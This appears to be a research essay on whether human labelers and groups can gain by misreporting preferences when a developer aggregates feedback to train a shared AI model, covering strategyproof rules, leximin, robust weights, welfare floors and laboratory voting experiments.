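For instance, suppose two models sit at 0 and 2, and two people have ideal points of 0.99 and 1.01. Say the rule picks the model at 0 (the other case is symmetric). If person 2's ideal point were 3, the model at 2 would leave nobody more than 1.01 away, while the model at 0 would leave person 2 at a distance of 3. A strategyproof rule must still pick the model at 0, because otherwise person 2 could claim 3 when their true ideal is 1.01 and get the model at 2, which is closer to that ideal.

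Recent work finds similar limits in related settings. According to *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Games Under a Prelocated Facility* (2026), the best factor a deterministic rule can achieve is still 2 when one facility already exists. *Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026) reports that when two facilities must go on listed sites along a line, the best factor for the largest cost is 3, even for lotteries in which no one can gain by lying, whatever the random outcome.

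### Groups with different weights

*Minimizing Inequity in Facility Location Games* (Guo and Zhou, 2026) extends these results from individuals to groups. Everyone has a private ideal point on a line and belongs to one or more publicly known groups. The designer gives each group a weight and tries to minimize the largest *group effect*, which is a group's weight times either its members' total distance or the distance of its farthest member. When the designer chooses a single point, each version has a strategyproof rule that keeps the largest group effect to at most twice the smallest possible value, whatever the weights.

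For total distance, the rule compares weighted head counts. At each point, it takes the largest weighted count of any one group's members at or below the point and the largest such count above it. It picks the lowest point where the first count is at least as large as the second. Suppose four people in a group with weight 1 want 0, and one person in a group with weight 5 wants 1. At 0 the counts are 4 and 5, so the rule moves on to 1. The largest group effect is then 4, compared with 5 at the median and 2.22 at the best point, $5/9$. The weights thus let the designer favor a small group without asking how unhappy its members are.

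When the objective is based on the farthest member, the rule takes the median of the heaviest group's reports and some fixed points. It ignores everyone outside that group, so here too a rule can achieve a factor of 2 while giving most people no say.

The factor grows when the designer places two points and each person uses the nearer one, as when a developer offers two models. If $w_{\max}$ and $w_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest group weights, the best deterministic strategyproof factor for the farthest-member version is

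$$1+\frac{w_{\max}}{w_{\min}}.$$

The rule that achieves this bound puts the models at the lowest and highest reports. Suppose a group with weight 1 is at 0, and a group with weight 3 has one member at $1/2$ and another at 1. The rule puts the models at 0 and 1, so the largest group effect is 1.5. Moving the first model to 0.375 would lower the largest effect to 0.375, so the ratio between the two is 4. When there are more than three people, Guo and Zhou's example for this bound puts some of the heavier group at 0, which lowers the ratio to 2. Moving those people to the lighter group restores it to 4.

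For total group distance with $n$ people, the factor for two models is $1+(n-2)\,w_{\max}/w_{\min}$. With three or more models, no deterministic strategyproof rule that treats people alike has a finite factor.

These growing factors compare the rule with the best set of two or three models, which is a harder standard than the best single model, so they don't mean that extra models make anyone worse off. If all weights are equal, putting two models at the lowest and highest reports leaves nobody more than half the span from the nearer one. That is as good for the worst-off as the best single model chosen knowing everyone's ideal points. So when ideal points lie on a line, a developer who can afford two models and let users choose between them can avoid the conflict between protecting the worst-off and keeping reports honest.

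### When people only accept or reject

A rule can fully serve the worst-off if people only distinguish acceptable results from unacceptable ones. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2004), in *Random Matching under Dichotomous Preferences*, consider two groups of people who need partners from the other group and find all acceptable partners equally good. Their rule is a lottery that equalizes everyone's chances of an acceptable partner as far as possible. No set of people on one side can all benefit by misreporting.

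*Leximin Allocations in the Real World* (Kurokawa, Procaccia and Shah, 2018) extends the idea to a California school district that had to share unused classrooms among charter schools. Each school reports how many rooms it needs and which buildings it would accept. A school succeeds if it gets all its rooms in one acceptable building. The *leximin* rule maximizes the lowest chance of success among the schools, then the second lowest, and so on.

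To see how this affects honesty, suppose a building has four free rooms. School 1 needs three and school 2 needs two, so the building can't fit both. The table compares leximin with a rule that fills as many rooms as possible.

| School 2's report | Result when the rule fills the most rooms | Result under leximin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 rooms, the truth | School 1 gets its rooms | Each school has a 1/2 chance |
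| 4 rooms | School 2 gets all the rooms | Each school has a 1/2 chance |
| 1 room | School 2 gets one room, which is too few | School 2 gets one room, which is too few |

Here schools can gain by exaggerating under the rule that aims for the highest total, but not under leximin, the rule that protects the worst-off. Every success counts as 1, so a school can't claim to want its rooms more than others do. It can lie only about what counts as success. If it asks for too little or says it would accept an unsuitable building, it may get rooms it can't use. If it asks for too much or refuses a suitable building, it becomes harder to place, and leximin never more than makes up for the added difficulty.

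In experiments based on the district's historical data, leximin also satisfied, on average, at least 98% of the largest number of schools any allocation could satisfy.

*Multi-unit Assignment under Dichotomous Preferences* (Ortega, 2017) shows that equalizing expected shares keeps reports honest when each person can receive several objects. But small changes to the rule can undo this. For example, groups can gain by lying if the rule stops counting objects that have enough copies for everyone who wants them.

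Dominant resource fairness, a rule for sharing computing clusters, applies the same idea to people who need several resources in fixed proportions. It equalizes each user's share of the resource they need most of. Suppose a cluster has 100 processors and 100 units of memory. Each of user A's tasks needs one processor and two units of memory, and each of user B's needs two processors and one unit of memory. A gets two thirds of the memory, B gets two thirds of the processors, and each can run about 33 tasks. If A claims to need two processors per task, the processors run out sooner and A can run only 25 tasks. If A claims to need ten times as much of everything, the allocation stays the same because only the proportions matter. Shah notes in lecture slides that this rule is easy to compute, whereas leximin for classrooms is not.

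### Why a shared model is different

When each classroom goes to a single school, yes-or-no preferences are enough to keep reports honest under a rule that protects the worst-off, but they are not enough when everyone uses the same model.

Suppose a developer can release model A, B or C. Labeler 1 accepts A and B, labeler 2 accepts only A, and labeler 3 accepts only C. Leximin picks A or C by a coin flip, so everyone has a $1/2$ chance of an acceptable model. If labeler 1 claims to accept only B, leximin gives each model a $1/3$ chance. Labeler 1 really accepts A and B, so their chance of an acceptable model rises to $2/3$, while the others' chances fall to $1/3$.

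Labeler 1 gains without exaggerating the strength of any preference. The lie works because labeler 2's report still leads the rule to pick A, and labeler 1 benefits from A despite having rejected it. A school can't benefit from a building it refuses. Kurokawa and colleagues state in a footnote that their proofs also cover people who accept or reject whole outcomes, but the example shows that this can't hold for outcomes that everybody shares.

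*Collective choice under dichotomous preferences* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong, 2005) shows that the problem extends beyond leximin. Choosing at random among the outcomes with the most approvals is efficient and strategyproof, and it treats all people and all outcomes alike. No rule with these properties can also guarantee each of $n$ people at least a $1/n$ chance of an acceptable outcome. In the example, the approval rule always picks A, so labeler 3 gets nothing. With one shared model and yes-or-no preferences, maximizing average welfare therefore keeps reports honest, but maximizing the lowest utility does not.

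### Honesty in the Alignment Game

A theorem in *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) is more optimistic, stating that honest reporting is weakly dominant for both the developer and the users of a shared model that repeatedly trains on its own outputs. In each round, the developer, called the Owner, selects outputs according to its own reward function, and the model trains on them. The users, treated as a single agent called the Public, then choose which new outputs to keep and share. Both select with a version of the Bradley–Terry formula.

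This follows from their result that, in the long run, only the Owner's favorite outputs survive, and among those, only the ones the Public likes best. An honest Owner always gets a favorite output and can't do better. The Public gets the best of the outputs the Owner leaves, and its report can't change which outputs those are. The strength of a preference has no effect because only the top choices matter.

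The process in the theorem therefore keeps reports honest but does not protect the worst-off. It is a dictatorship of the Owner, in which the Public only breaks the Owner's ties. If the Owner has a single favorite, the model produces it even if the Public hates it.

The assumptions also exclude most of the situations in which misreporting matters. They treat the Public as one agent, which removes disagreement among users. They also require that preferences never change and that the model reproduces each selection perfectly. Utility counts only in the limit of infinitely many rounds. Over any finite number of rounds, an Owner who reports stronger preferences makes its favorite outputs spread faster, so it can benefit from exaggerating.

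There is a further problem with how the Public's choices enter later training. Falahati and colleagues' idealized equation passes only the Owner's selection on to the next model. Taken literally, this means that the Public has no lasting influence at all. If later models inherited both selections and each side chose from a large pool, the share of an output $x$ would grow each round in proportion to

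$$e^{r_O(x)+r_P(x)},$$

where $r_O$ and $r_P$ are the two reported rewards. The model would then converge on the output with the highest total reward, and exaggeration would pay as it does under averaging. For example, suppose the Owner values three outputs at 1, 0.6 and 0, and the Public values them at 0, 0.6 and 1. Honest reports lead to the middle output. If the Owner doubles its reported rewards, the model converges on the Owner's favorite instead.

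The experiments don't show which description is right. In one, Falahati and colleagues repeatedly trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, with a Public that wanted replies of five or six words. The replies settled at around four words. The paper gives the Owner's preferred length as one to three words in one place and three to four in another, so four words could be either the Owner's choice or a compromise. Neither side misreported in any of the experiments.

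### Which conditions preference data could meet

The results for a line could apply to a single adjustable setting, such as the length of a model's answers. The developer would ask people for their ideal setting instead of having them compare responses. The median stays strategyproof as long as each person likes the outcome less the farther it moves from their ideal point, even if some people mind much more than others. The factor of 2 doesn't carry over, because it depends on a unit of distance mattering equally to everyone. Someone who would barely notice longer answers may report the same ideal length as someone who can't use them.

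A thumbs-up button collects yes-or-no feedback, but the people using it may have finer-grained preferences. Someone who values three models at 1, 0.6 and 0 may approve only the first to help it win, or the first two to block the third. It is more plausible to assume yes-or-no preferences for requirements that a response either meets or fails, such as being in a language the user can read. Even then, a developer who trains one model for everybody can't rely on leximin to keep people's reports honest.

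Leximin and dominant resource fairness would be more useful for dividing things that a developer can give to one group and withhold from another, such as a computing budget that departments share to fine-tune their own models.

Guo and Zhou's rules need group memberships that people can't fake. A service for several hospitals could get these memberships from its contracts. MaxMin-RLHF doesn't meet this condition, because it infers the groups from people's answers.

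## Whether robustness to uncertain weights makes manipulation easier or harder

Guo and Zhou's rules take each group's weight as given. A designer who is unsure of the weights may prefer to guard against every weighting in a set, which changes what labelers can gain by misreporting. The effect depends on how the designer sets the weights. The designer may fix them in advance without telling the labelers; wait for the reports and then assume the least favorable weights in the set, as the weight-set objective requires; or estimate them from the reports.

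### Weights that are fixed but secret

Labelers can often benefit from lying without knowing their weight, so keeping weights secret may not deter them. Wojtowicz and colleagues find that in pooled training with noisy labels, a labeler gains from exaggerating at any positive weight, because the weight only multiplies the gain. Under a weighted sum of utilities, a labeler can also safely overstate all their utilities in proportion, whatever the weights are.

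Under random dictatorship, keeping the lottery's odds secret neither helps nor hinders honest reporting. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that honesty remains optimal for people who don't know the odds, provided that the odds don't depend on their reports.

Secrecy does matter when the best lie depends on the weight. Suppose the outcome is a weighted mean of points on a line, everyone else reports 0, and a labeler with weight $w$ has an ideal point of 1. They would like to report $1/w$, which is 5 if their weight is 0.2 and 2 if it is 0.5. If they report 5 and their weight turns out to be 0.5, the outcome is 2.5, far past their ideal. A labeler who wants to minimize the expected squared distance should report

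$$r=\frac{\mathbb{E}[w]}{\mathbb{E}[w^2]}.$$

If the two weights are equally likely, this is about 2.4. The risk of overshooting makes the lie smaller but doesn't eliminate it, because $w^2$ is smaller than $w$ for any weight strictly between 0 and 1. Honesty is the best report only if the weight is always 0 or 1, which makes the rule random dictatorship.

*Strategic Voting Under Uncertainty About the Voting Method* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2019) studies a related kind of secrecy, in which voters know everyone else's ballots but not which of several voting methods will count them. With three candidates and seven voters, there are 29% of possible elections under plurality in which some voter could be sure of a better result by lying. If the method might instead be Hare, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, the figure drops to 9%. But it is also 9% when voters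 know the method is Hare, so the uncertainty lowers it no further than Hare alone, and a lie that has to work under both methods can't work more often than under either one. Uncertainty has a larger effect for some other pairs of methods. With three candidates and at least four voters, for example, no lie is sure to help if the method could be either Borda or Baldwin's, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the lowest Borda score.

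The results are less encouraging if voters will tell any lie that can't hurt and might help. With seven voters, someone then has a reason to lie in more elections when voters don't know whether Borda or Hare applies than when they know it is Borda or know it is Hare. Labelers are closer to this kind of voter, since the basic model has no penalty for a false report. A developer who regularly retrains a model may also find it hard to keep the weights secret, because labelers can see whose preferences each new version follows.

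### Weights chosen after the reports arrive

Under the weight-set objective, labelers can influence which weights turn out to be the least favorable. To see how, suppose labeler $i$ adds the same amount $t$ to their reported utility from every policy. The value of the objective becomes

$$V(t)=\max_\pi\min_{w\in W}\Big[\sum_j w_j\,U_j(\pi)+w_i\,t\Big].$$

If the policy may randomize and $W$ is convex, the minimax theorem allows us to swap the maximum and the minimum:

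$$V(t)=\min_{w\in W}\big[g(w)+w_i\,t\big],\qquad g(w)=\max_\pi\sum_j w_j\,U_j(\pi).$$

Each choice of weights gives a straight line in $t$ with slope $w_i$, and $V$ is the lowest of these lines at each $t$. So a small change in labeler $i$'s report changes the objective at a rate equal to labeler $i$'s weight under the worst-case choice of weights. That weight is always $1/k$ under equal averaging, can be as high as 1 under the worst-off objective, and is at most $c$ if the designer caps every weight at $c$.

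The lowest of several straight lines either keeps the same slope or gets steeper as $t$ falls. A labeler who subtracts a constant from all their ratings therefore never reduces their own weight and may increase it.

Under the worst-off objective, a large enough subtraction gets any labeler their favorite model, but a limited weight set restricts how much this lie can achieve. In the earlier table, labeler 1 got 20, 14 and 10 from models A, B and C, and labeler 2 got 4, 9 and 10. With labeler 1's weight between 0.4 and 0.6, the designer chose B. If labeler 1 subtracts 12 from every rating, the lowest weighted sums become 5.6 for A, 4.8 for B and 2.8 for C, so A wins and labeler 1's true utility rises from 14 to 20. Labeler 2 prefers C but can't get it by subtracting any amount, because their weight can't exceed 0.6, and at that weight B's sum is still 1 higher than C's.

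The pessimistic median rule also uses a worst case, but over errors in the estimated rewards, so labelers can't increase their weight this way.

### A majority and a minority

Labelers care more about the outcome than about the value of the objective. A small example, which is an original calculation and not a published result, shows how a set of possible weights changes their influence on the outcome.

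Two groups, each acting as one labeler, must agree on a number $y$. The majority's ideal point is 0 and the minority's is 1, and each group's loss is its squared distance from $y$. They report $a$ and $b$. The designer thinks the minority should have a weight of about 0.2 but allows for an error of up to $d$, and so solves

$$\min_y\;\max_{|w-0.2|\le d}\Big[w\,(y-b)^2+(1-w)\,(y-a)^2\Big].$$

The worst case gives as much weight as possible to the group farther from $y$. For $d$ up to 0.3, that is the minority, and the best choice is the weighted mean

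$$y=(0.8-d)\,a+(0.2+d)\,b.$$

If $d$ exceeds 0.2, the lower end of the range stops at zero, but this doesn't affect the result. With honest reports, the outcome is $0.2+d$. The minority's leverage is also $0.2+d$, and the majority's is $0.8-d$. The outcome reaches the midpoint at $d=0.3$, and increasing $d$ further has no effect.

Robustness here shifts leverage from the majority to the minority without changing the total. The next table shows how the groups can use their leverage if reports must lie between −1 and 2. In the last column, neither group can do better by changing its report.

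| Error allowed, $d$ | Outcome with honest reports | Only the minority exaggerates | Only the majority exaggerates | Both exaggerate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The minority's power to manipulate grows. If the majority is honest, the minority can exaggerate to move the outcome 0.2 closer to its ideal when $d=0$ and 0.5 closer when $d=0.3$. The majority has less influence on the outcome when $d=0.3$, but its possible gain from lying rises by the same amount as the minority's, because the honest outcome is farther from the majority's ideal. To get this gain, the majority has to report −1 instead of −0.25.

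The last column is more favorable to robustness. Under plain averaging, the outcome is 0 when both groups exaggerate, so the minority loses even the small influence it would have had if both were honest. At $d=0.3$ the two lies cancel, and the outcome is the same as if both groups had been honest. The values in between depend on the range of numbers the form accepts. If it accepted numbers from −2 to 3, the outcome at $d=0.2$ would be 0 instead of 0.2.

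These effects matter mainly for groups that coordinate. Suppose the majority has 800 members, the minority has 200, and each group's report is the mean of its members' reports. Each member's leverage is 0.001 under plain averaging. At $d=0.3$, it rises to 0.0025 for a minority member and falls to about 0.0006 for a majority member.

A designer can also be cautious about the weights in a way that gives the minority no extra leverage. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* mentions minimax-regret approaches as possibly less manipulable than Borda-like averaging, without testing the idea. In the example, it depends on what regret means. Let the outcome lie a fraction $s$ of the way from $a$ to $b$. If the correct weight is $w$, the best fraction is $w$, and the designer's loss exceeds the best possible by

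$$(b-a)^2\,(s-w)^2.$$

The designer minimizes the worst case of this excess by setting $s$ to the middle of the range of weights, which is 0.2 for every $d$ up to 0.2. The minority therefore has the same leverage as under averaging. But if regret is each group's loss relative to its ideal outcome, minimizing the largest regret selects the midpoint, which gives both groups a leverage of $1/2$.

### More than two groups

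When $k$ equally weighted groups lie on a line, full robustness selects the midpoint between the two extreme groups. As in the example of five people, each extreme group then has a leverage of $1/2$ instead of $1/k$, and small changes in the other groups' reports have no effect. Robustness therefore greatly raises the largest leverage when there are many groups, although it lowered the largest leverage from 0.8 to 0.5 in the majority–minority example.

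A group that can't move the outcome with a small misreport can sometimes still move it with a large one. If three groups have ideal points of 0, 0.7 and 1, the midpoint between the extremes is 0.5. The middle group can report 1.4, which makes it the new extreme and moves the midpoint to 0.7, its true ideal point.

Capping the weights limits how much a report can affect the objective, as derived earlier, but it doesn't always limit leverage over the outcome. Suppose four equal groups have ideal points of −2, −1, 1 and 2.3, losses are again squared distances, and no group's weight can exceed 0.3. The designer chooses 0. In the worst case, the two outer groups have weights of 0.3 each, and the two inner groups, which are equally far from 0, share the remaining 0.4. If the group at 1 reports 1.1 instead, the outcome moves to 0.05. The group's leverage is therefore $1/2$, which is above the cap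 and twice what it would be under averaging.

This happens because the inner groups are tied. If the outcome moved away from the point halfway between them, the worst-case weights would shift toward the group farther from the outcome, pulling it back. The outcome therefore follows the halfway point, and small changes in the outer groups' reports have no effect. A designer who adopts a cap to limit manipulation would need to check for such ties.

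### Welfare floors and effective weights

A designer can also protect people by guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Wojtowicz and colleagues maximize average welfare subject to a *welfare floor* $b_i$ for each labeler. In terms of the impact vector $\psi$, which summarizes a model's effects on everybody, the problem is

$$\max_\psi\;\sum_i w_i\,\langle\theta_i,\psi\rangle\quad\text{subject to}\quad \langle\theta_i,\psi\rangle\ge b_i\ \text{for every } i.$$

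The solution also maximizes an ordinary weighted sum in which labeler $i$'s *effective weight* is $w_i+\eta_i$. The extra weight $\eta_i$ is never negative, and it is zero for any labeler who ends up above their floor.

Floors can thus produce anything from plain averaging to the worst-off objective. If the floors are low enough, nobody receives extra weight and the result is the plain average. If the designer raises everyone's floor to the highest level that all can reach together, the only solutions left are those of the worst-off objective.

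The extra weights are themselves a worst case chosen after the reports arrive, because they solve

$$\min_{\eta\ge 0}\;\max_\psi\;\Big[\sum_i (w_i+\eta_i)\,\langle\theta_i,\psi\rangle-\sum_i\eta_i\,b_i\Big].$$

By the same reasoning, raising labeler $i$'s reported utility everywhere by a small amount changes the objective at a rate of $w_i+\eta_i$. Nothing in this formula limits $\eta_i$, whereas a weight set has a largest weight.

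A labeler can gain by reporting harm that triggers the floor. In the earlier example with brevity and caution, suppose nine labelers have the parameter $(2,1)$ and a tenth has $(-1,3)$. Suppose also that nobody may do worse than under a coin flip, so the floor is zero. If everyone reports honestly, the model is always brief and cautious. The tenth labeler then gets $1/2$, well above the floor, and has an effective weight of 0.1 like everyone else.

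Now suppose the tenth labeler reports $(-3,1)$, which has the same length but mostly emphasizes disliking brevity. Plain averaging would still pick the same model, so the lie would achieve nothing without a floor. With the floor, that model appears to give the tenth labeler a utility of $-1/2$, so the designer has to reduce the share of brief responses from all to two thirds. The tenth labeler's true utility rises from 0.5 to 0.67, and everyone else's falls from 0.75 to 0.42. The tenth labeler's effective weight becomes 0.6, six times that of anyone else.

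The choice of floor determines which lies work. Exaggerating only the strength of one's true preferences can't trigger a floor of zero, because multiplying a utility by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Nor can it trigger a floor set at a fixed fraction of the labeler's own best achievable utility, another option that Wojtowicz and colleagues suggest. But it can trigger a floor at a fixed negative number such as $-0.1$. Someone who really loses 0.05 could claim preferences four times as strong, appear to lose 0.2 and receive extra weight.

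The designer could also set each person's floor at what random dictatorship would give them. Honest labelers would then do at least as well as under random dictatorship, whatever the others report. They could still gain by lying, but honesty would carry less risk.

On the Community Alignment data, Wojtowicz and colleagues find that the loss from floors comes from a small number of annotators. If the designer removes one of them, that person's floor no longer constrains the model and everyone else benefits. There are so few because the preferences have 15 dimensions, and in a linear optimization with 15 variables, normally at most 15 constraints carry extra weight. So no more than about 15 of the 2,387 annotators would receive extra weight, and a strategic annotator would want to be among them.

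Wojtowicz and colleagues also describe the opposite safeguard, which limits how much worse off accommodating one person may make everyone else. People whose preferences reach that limit get less weight relative to others. With $N$ equally weighted people, though, the reduction is only of order $1/N$.

The two safeguards can conflict. Suppose the designer in the brevity example also requires that the other nine labelers lose no more than 0.1 compared with plain averaging. After the tenth labeler's lie, no model satisfies both safeguards, because the floor allows brief responses at most two thirds of the time and the new limit requires them at least 90% of the time. The designer has to relax one safeguard without knowing whether the reported harm is real.

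### Weights inferred from the reports

If the designer estimates weights from the reports, labelers can influence the outcome both through the position they report and through the weight it earns them. Suppose the majority reports 0 and the minority reports $b$ and receives a weight $w(b)$. The outcome is $y=w(b)\,b$, so the minority's leverage is

$$\frac{dy}{db}=w(b)+b\,w'(b).$$

If people who seem farther from the majority get more weight, the second term adds to their leverage. With $w(b)=0.2+0.1b$, an honest minority at 1 has a weight of 0.3 and a leverage of 0.4. Reporting 2 instead moves the outcome from 0.3 to 0.8, compared with 0.6 if the weight were fixed at 0.3. Srewa and colleagues' system, which gives more weight to groups with low scores, has this structure, as does any rule that relies on the group sizes people claim. A weight set estimated from the reports can have the same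 problem if greater disagreement widens the range of weights.

Inferred weights can also reduce leverage. With $w(b)=0.3/b$, the outcome is 0.3 for any report of at least 0.3, so exaggerating has no effect. Rules that discount extreme reports have a similar effect, but a group that really is far from the others then can't get more influence by saying so.

*Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) proves that if a rule accepts all admissible judgments and nobody can manipulate it, the group's judgment on an issue can depend only on people's judgments about that issue. The designer of such a rule therefore cannot infer a person's weight on one issue from their answers on another.

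For instance, suppose people whose preferences on brevity seem poorly met get extra weight on caution. Someone who knows they will lose on brevity could exaggerate their dissatisfaction to gain more influence over caution. Treating each issue separately, as the theorem requires, is necessary to prevent manipulation but not sufficient, since plain averaging can do this and still reward exaggeration.

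Even if the designer calculates each labeler's weight only from other people's answers, a labeler could misreport to lower the weight of someone they disagree with. To prevent this, the designer needs evidence about the weights that no labeler's report can affect, such as a census of the people who will use the model.

### What published results come closest

No published theorem appears to establish how the largest possible gain from misreporting changes as a weight set grows. Several papers answer a related question about the price of honesty: how much worse a strategyproof rule must do than the best possible outcome as the objective moves from the total cost toward the largest individual cost. They measure the cost of an outcome by

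$$\Big(\sum_i d_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $d_i$ is person $i$'s distance from it. At $p=1$ this is the total distance, and as $p$ grows it approaches the largest distance. On a line, *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) shows that the median has the best approximation ratio of any deterministic strategyproof rule, namely $2^{1-1/p}$. At $p=2$ this is 1.41, between the factors of 1 for the total distance and 2 for the largest.

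*Strategyproof Mechanisms for Euclidean Facility Location Problems under $L_p$-norm Social Cost* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2026) extends this to points on a plane. Taking the median of each coordinate gives a ratio of 1.41 for $p$ up to 2 and $2^{1-1/p}$ for larger $p$. No deterministic strategyproof rule that treats people alike can achieve a lower ratio.

They also study a lottery that chooses the mean of the reports half the time and a random person's reported point the other half. With $n$ people, exaggerating by one unit moves the mean by $1/n$, for an expected gain of at most $1/(2n)$. But with probability $1/(2n)$ the lottery picks the liar's own report, and the exaggeration then adds one unit to their distance, so the lie gains nothing on balance. For every cost measure in a broad class that includes those above, this lottery's ratio is at most $2-1/n$.

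Chan and colleagues prove their broadest results for any *symmetric monotone norm*, a cost measure that treats everyone alike and never falls when someone's distance rises. The worst weighted total over a weight set is such a norm if the set treats everyone alike, as it does when all the weights have the same cap. So in the plane, the coordinate medians stay within a factor of 2 however much uncertainty about the weights the designer allows. The result doesn't cover a range like $0.2\pm d$ for one particular group, although Guo and Zhou's rules achieve the same factor on a line when the weights are unequal but known to everyone.

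On a line, there is a tighter bound for common caps. Suppose no group can count for more than $\kappa$ times its equal share. Then the worst weighted distance from the median is at most $\kappa$ times the average distance. The median has the lowest average distance of any point, and the average distance from any point can't exceed the worst weighted distance from it. So the median's worst weighted distance is within a factor of $\kappa$ of the lowest possible, or within 2 if $\kappa$ is larger than that. For example, if a designer lets any group count for up to 50% more than its equal share, using the median to get honest reports makes the worst weighted distance at most 1.5 times the lowest possible. The bound is exact when half the groups are at 0 and half at 1.

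Guaranteeing honesty thus means giving up more as the objective becomes more robust. This does not show that people gain more by lying under the robust objective itself, because the guarantee requires replacing that objective with a median or a lottery.

Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) study incentives under the worst-off objective directly in *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*. In their model, people answer a list of yes-or-no questions whose logical connections rule out some combinations of answers. Each person wants the group's answers to differ from their own on as few questions as possible. They prove that a rule can't be strategyproof if it always minimizes the largest number of differences between any person's answers and the group's.

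Suppose the only permitted combinations are 000000, 110000, 111000 and 111111, where 1 means yes. One person reports 000000 and another believes 111000. If both report honestly, the rule picks 110000, which differs from each person's report by at most two answers. If the second person instead claims 111111, the rule picks 111000, which is exactly what they believe.

They also find that under such a rule, nobody gains by staying silent or by reporting the exact opposite of what they believe. An alternative rule, which minimizes the gap between the best-off and worst-off person, does not guarantee either result. This favors the worst-off objective over one that aims for equality, but it offers little protection against exaggeration, because people who exaggerate overstate a preference they already hold rather than reverse or hide it.

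### What would settle the question

A useful theorem would bound the gain from any misreport, however large, in terms of the weight set. A bound that covered only small misreports would miss the middle group that reported 1.4. The theorem would also have to distinguish what a group can gain when everyone else is honest from what happens when all groups exaggerate, because in the majority–minority example these two cases have opposite effects on the minority's protection. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists the broader open problem of designing incentives, sampling and aggregation together so that annotators can't steer a model.

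Researchers could also simulate misreporting with existing data. They could treat the preferences fitted to the Community Alignment annotators as true, then look for the misreport that would benefit each annotator most at several cap levels or welfare floors. Next, they could let the annotators adjust their reports in response to one another's misreports. Wojtowicz and colleagues have published code that calculates exactly which impacts are possible for a dataset, so the simulation wouldn't require training a new model for every report.

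A simulation would need to search thoroughly for profitable lies. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* reports that, in auctions designed by neural networks, weak searches miss the best misreports and make a mechanism look harder to manipulate than it is. A simulation that found small gains from lying would be convincing only if stronger searches found small gains too.

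## Whether annotators and groups misreport in practice

A computer search can find the lies that would benefit each labeler, but real people may not tell them. To misreport on purpose, a labeler has to care what the model does, know roughly how the developer will combine the answers, and expect their own answers to affect the result. Someone who rates responses for a wage and never uses the model gains little by changing it. A hospital that will rely on the model for years has much more to gain and is more likely to find out how the developer weighs its feedback.

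### What developers ask annotators to do

Whether an answer counts as a misreport depends on what the developer wanted to know. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the *extension* model, they apply the designers' own preferences to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the *evidence* model, they supply information about facts or about what a community thinks. In the *authority* model, they help decide, as representatives of the population, how the system should behave.

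OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, is Coyne's main example of extension. The researchers wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences", and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Annotators who sincerely reported their own tastes in this system would be making a mistake. The only reason the job gives them to misreport is to hide disagreement with the researchers. That could suppress minority views without anyone trying to steer the model.

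Coyne says Anthropic's early work fits the evidence model better because it let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter the workers by agreement. People can give false evidence to steer a model, but if the question is factual, the developer can compare their answers with other people's or an expert's.

The motive to misreport is strongest under the authority model, where people speak for themselves or their group and their answers are supposed to bind the developer. Coyne places Group Robust Preference Optimization under this model because its designers justify favoring badly served groups as a matter of equity. Coyne advises against checking these annotators' answers against one another or against the designers' own labels, since people with different values should disagree. Developers therefore have fewer ways to catch misreporting by these annotators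 than by those in other roles.

Instructions can also give annotators some of the knowledge they need to answer strategically. For example, Coyne suggests asking annotators under the authority model whether the system "should not be able to produce this output", which reveals how the developer will use their answers. Many real instructions, however, don't specify whose standard to apply. Some annotators may then report their own view while others guess the company's, and the developer can't tell a false report from an honest answer to a different question.

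### Voting by mean and by median in the laboratory

Economists can observe misreporting directly in a laboratory because they assign the preferences. They tell each subject which outcome will pay them the most, so they know when a report differs from the assigned preference.

In an early experiment of this kind, *Strategy versus sincerity in mean voting*, Marchese and Montefiori (2011) had people vote on the quantity of a public good, which was set by the mean of their votes. Theoretical models had disagreed about how much people would exaggerate. The outcomes lay between those of honest voting and full exaggeration.

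In *A Two-Party System under the Proportional Rule is Possible* (De Sinopoli, Iannantuoni and colleagues, 2018), 168 students played in groups of 21. Each student received a position from 0 to 20 and chose a number in the same range. Students earned more the closer the mean of the chosen numbers was to their position. Among students who knew how the positions were distributed, 44% of choices were at the end of the scale nearer the student's position and only 9% were honest. Most of the rest fell between the student's position and that end. Withholding precise information about the other positions made no significant difference, which is consistent with exaggeration requiring little knowledge of what others want.

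Students near the ends of the scale reported the extreme more often than those near the middle, but this difference is partly due to how a strategic choice was defined. A student at 19 has to exaggerate by only one unit to reach 20, while a student at 11 has to exaggerate by nine.

If everyone in these groups had exaggerated fully, the exaggerations would have canceled out. With one person at each position from 0 to 20, the mean of honest answers is 10, and the mean is still 10 if everyone below the middle chooses 0 and everyone above it chooses 20. A developer who saw only a sensible final outcome could therefore miss widespread misreporting.

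Puppe and Rollmann (2021), in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems. A Laboratory Experiment*, divided 120 people into groups of five, each of which split 100 units of money among three projects. Half the groups used the mean of their members' proposals. The others used a *normalized median*, which takes the median for each project and then scales the three medians to add up to 100. Members of each group voted first without knowing one another's ideal splits and later with that information, for a total of 2,880 individual votes.

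| | Mean | Normalized median |
|---|---|---|
| Honest votes | 6% | 19% |
| Group outcomes that matched honest voting | 0% | 14% |
| Average payoff per round, in the experiment's currency | 33.3 | 39.3 |

People quickly learned to exaggerate when the outcome was the mean of their votes. When they didn't know the others' preferences, the share of honest votes fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth.

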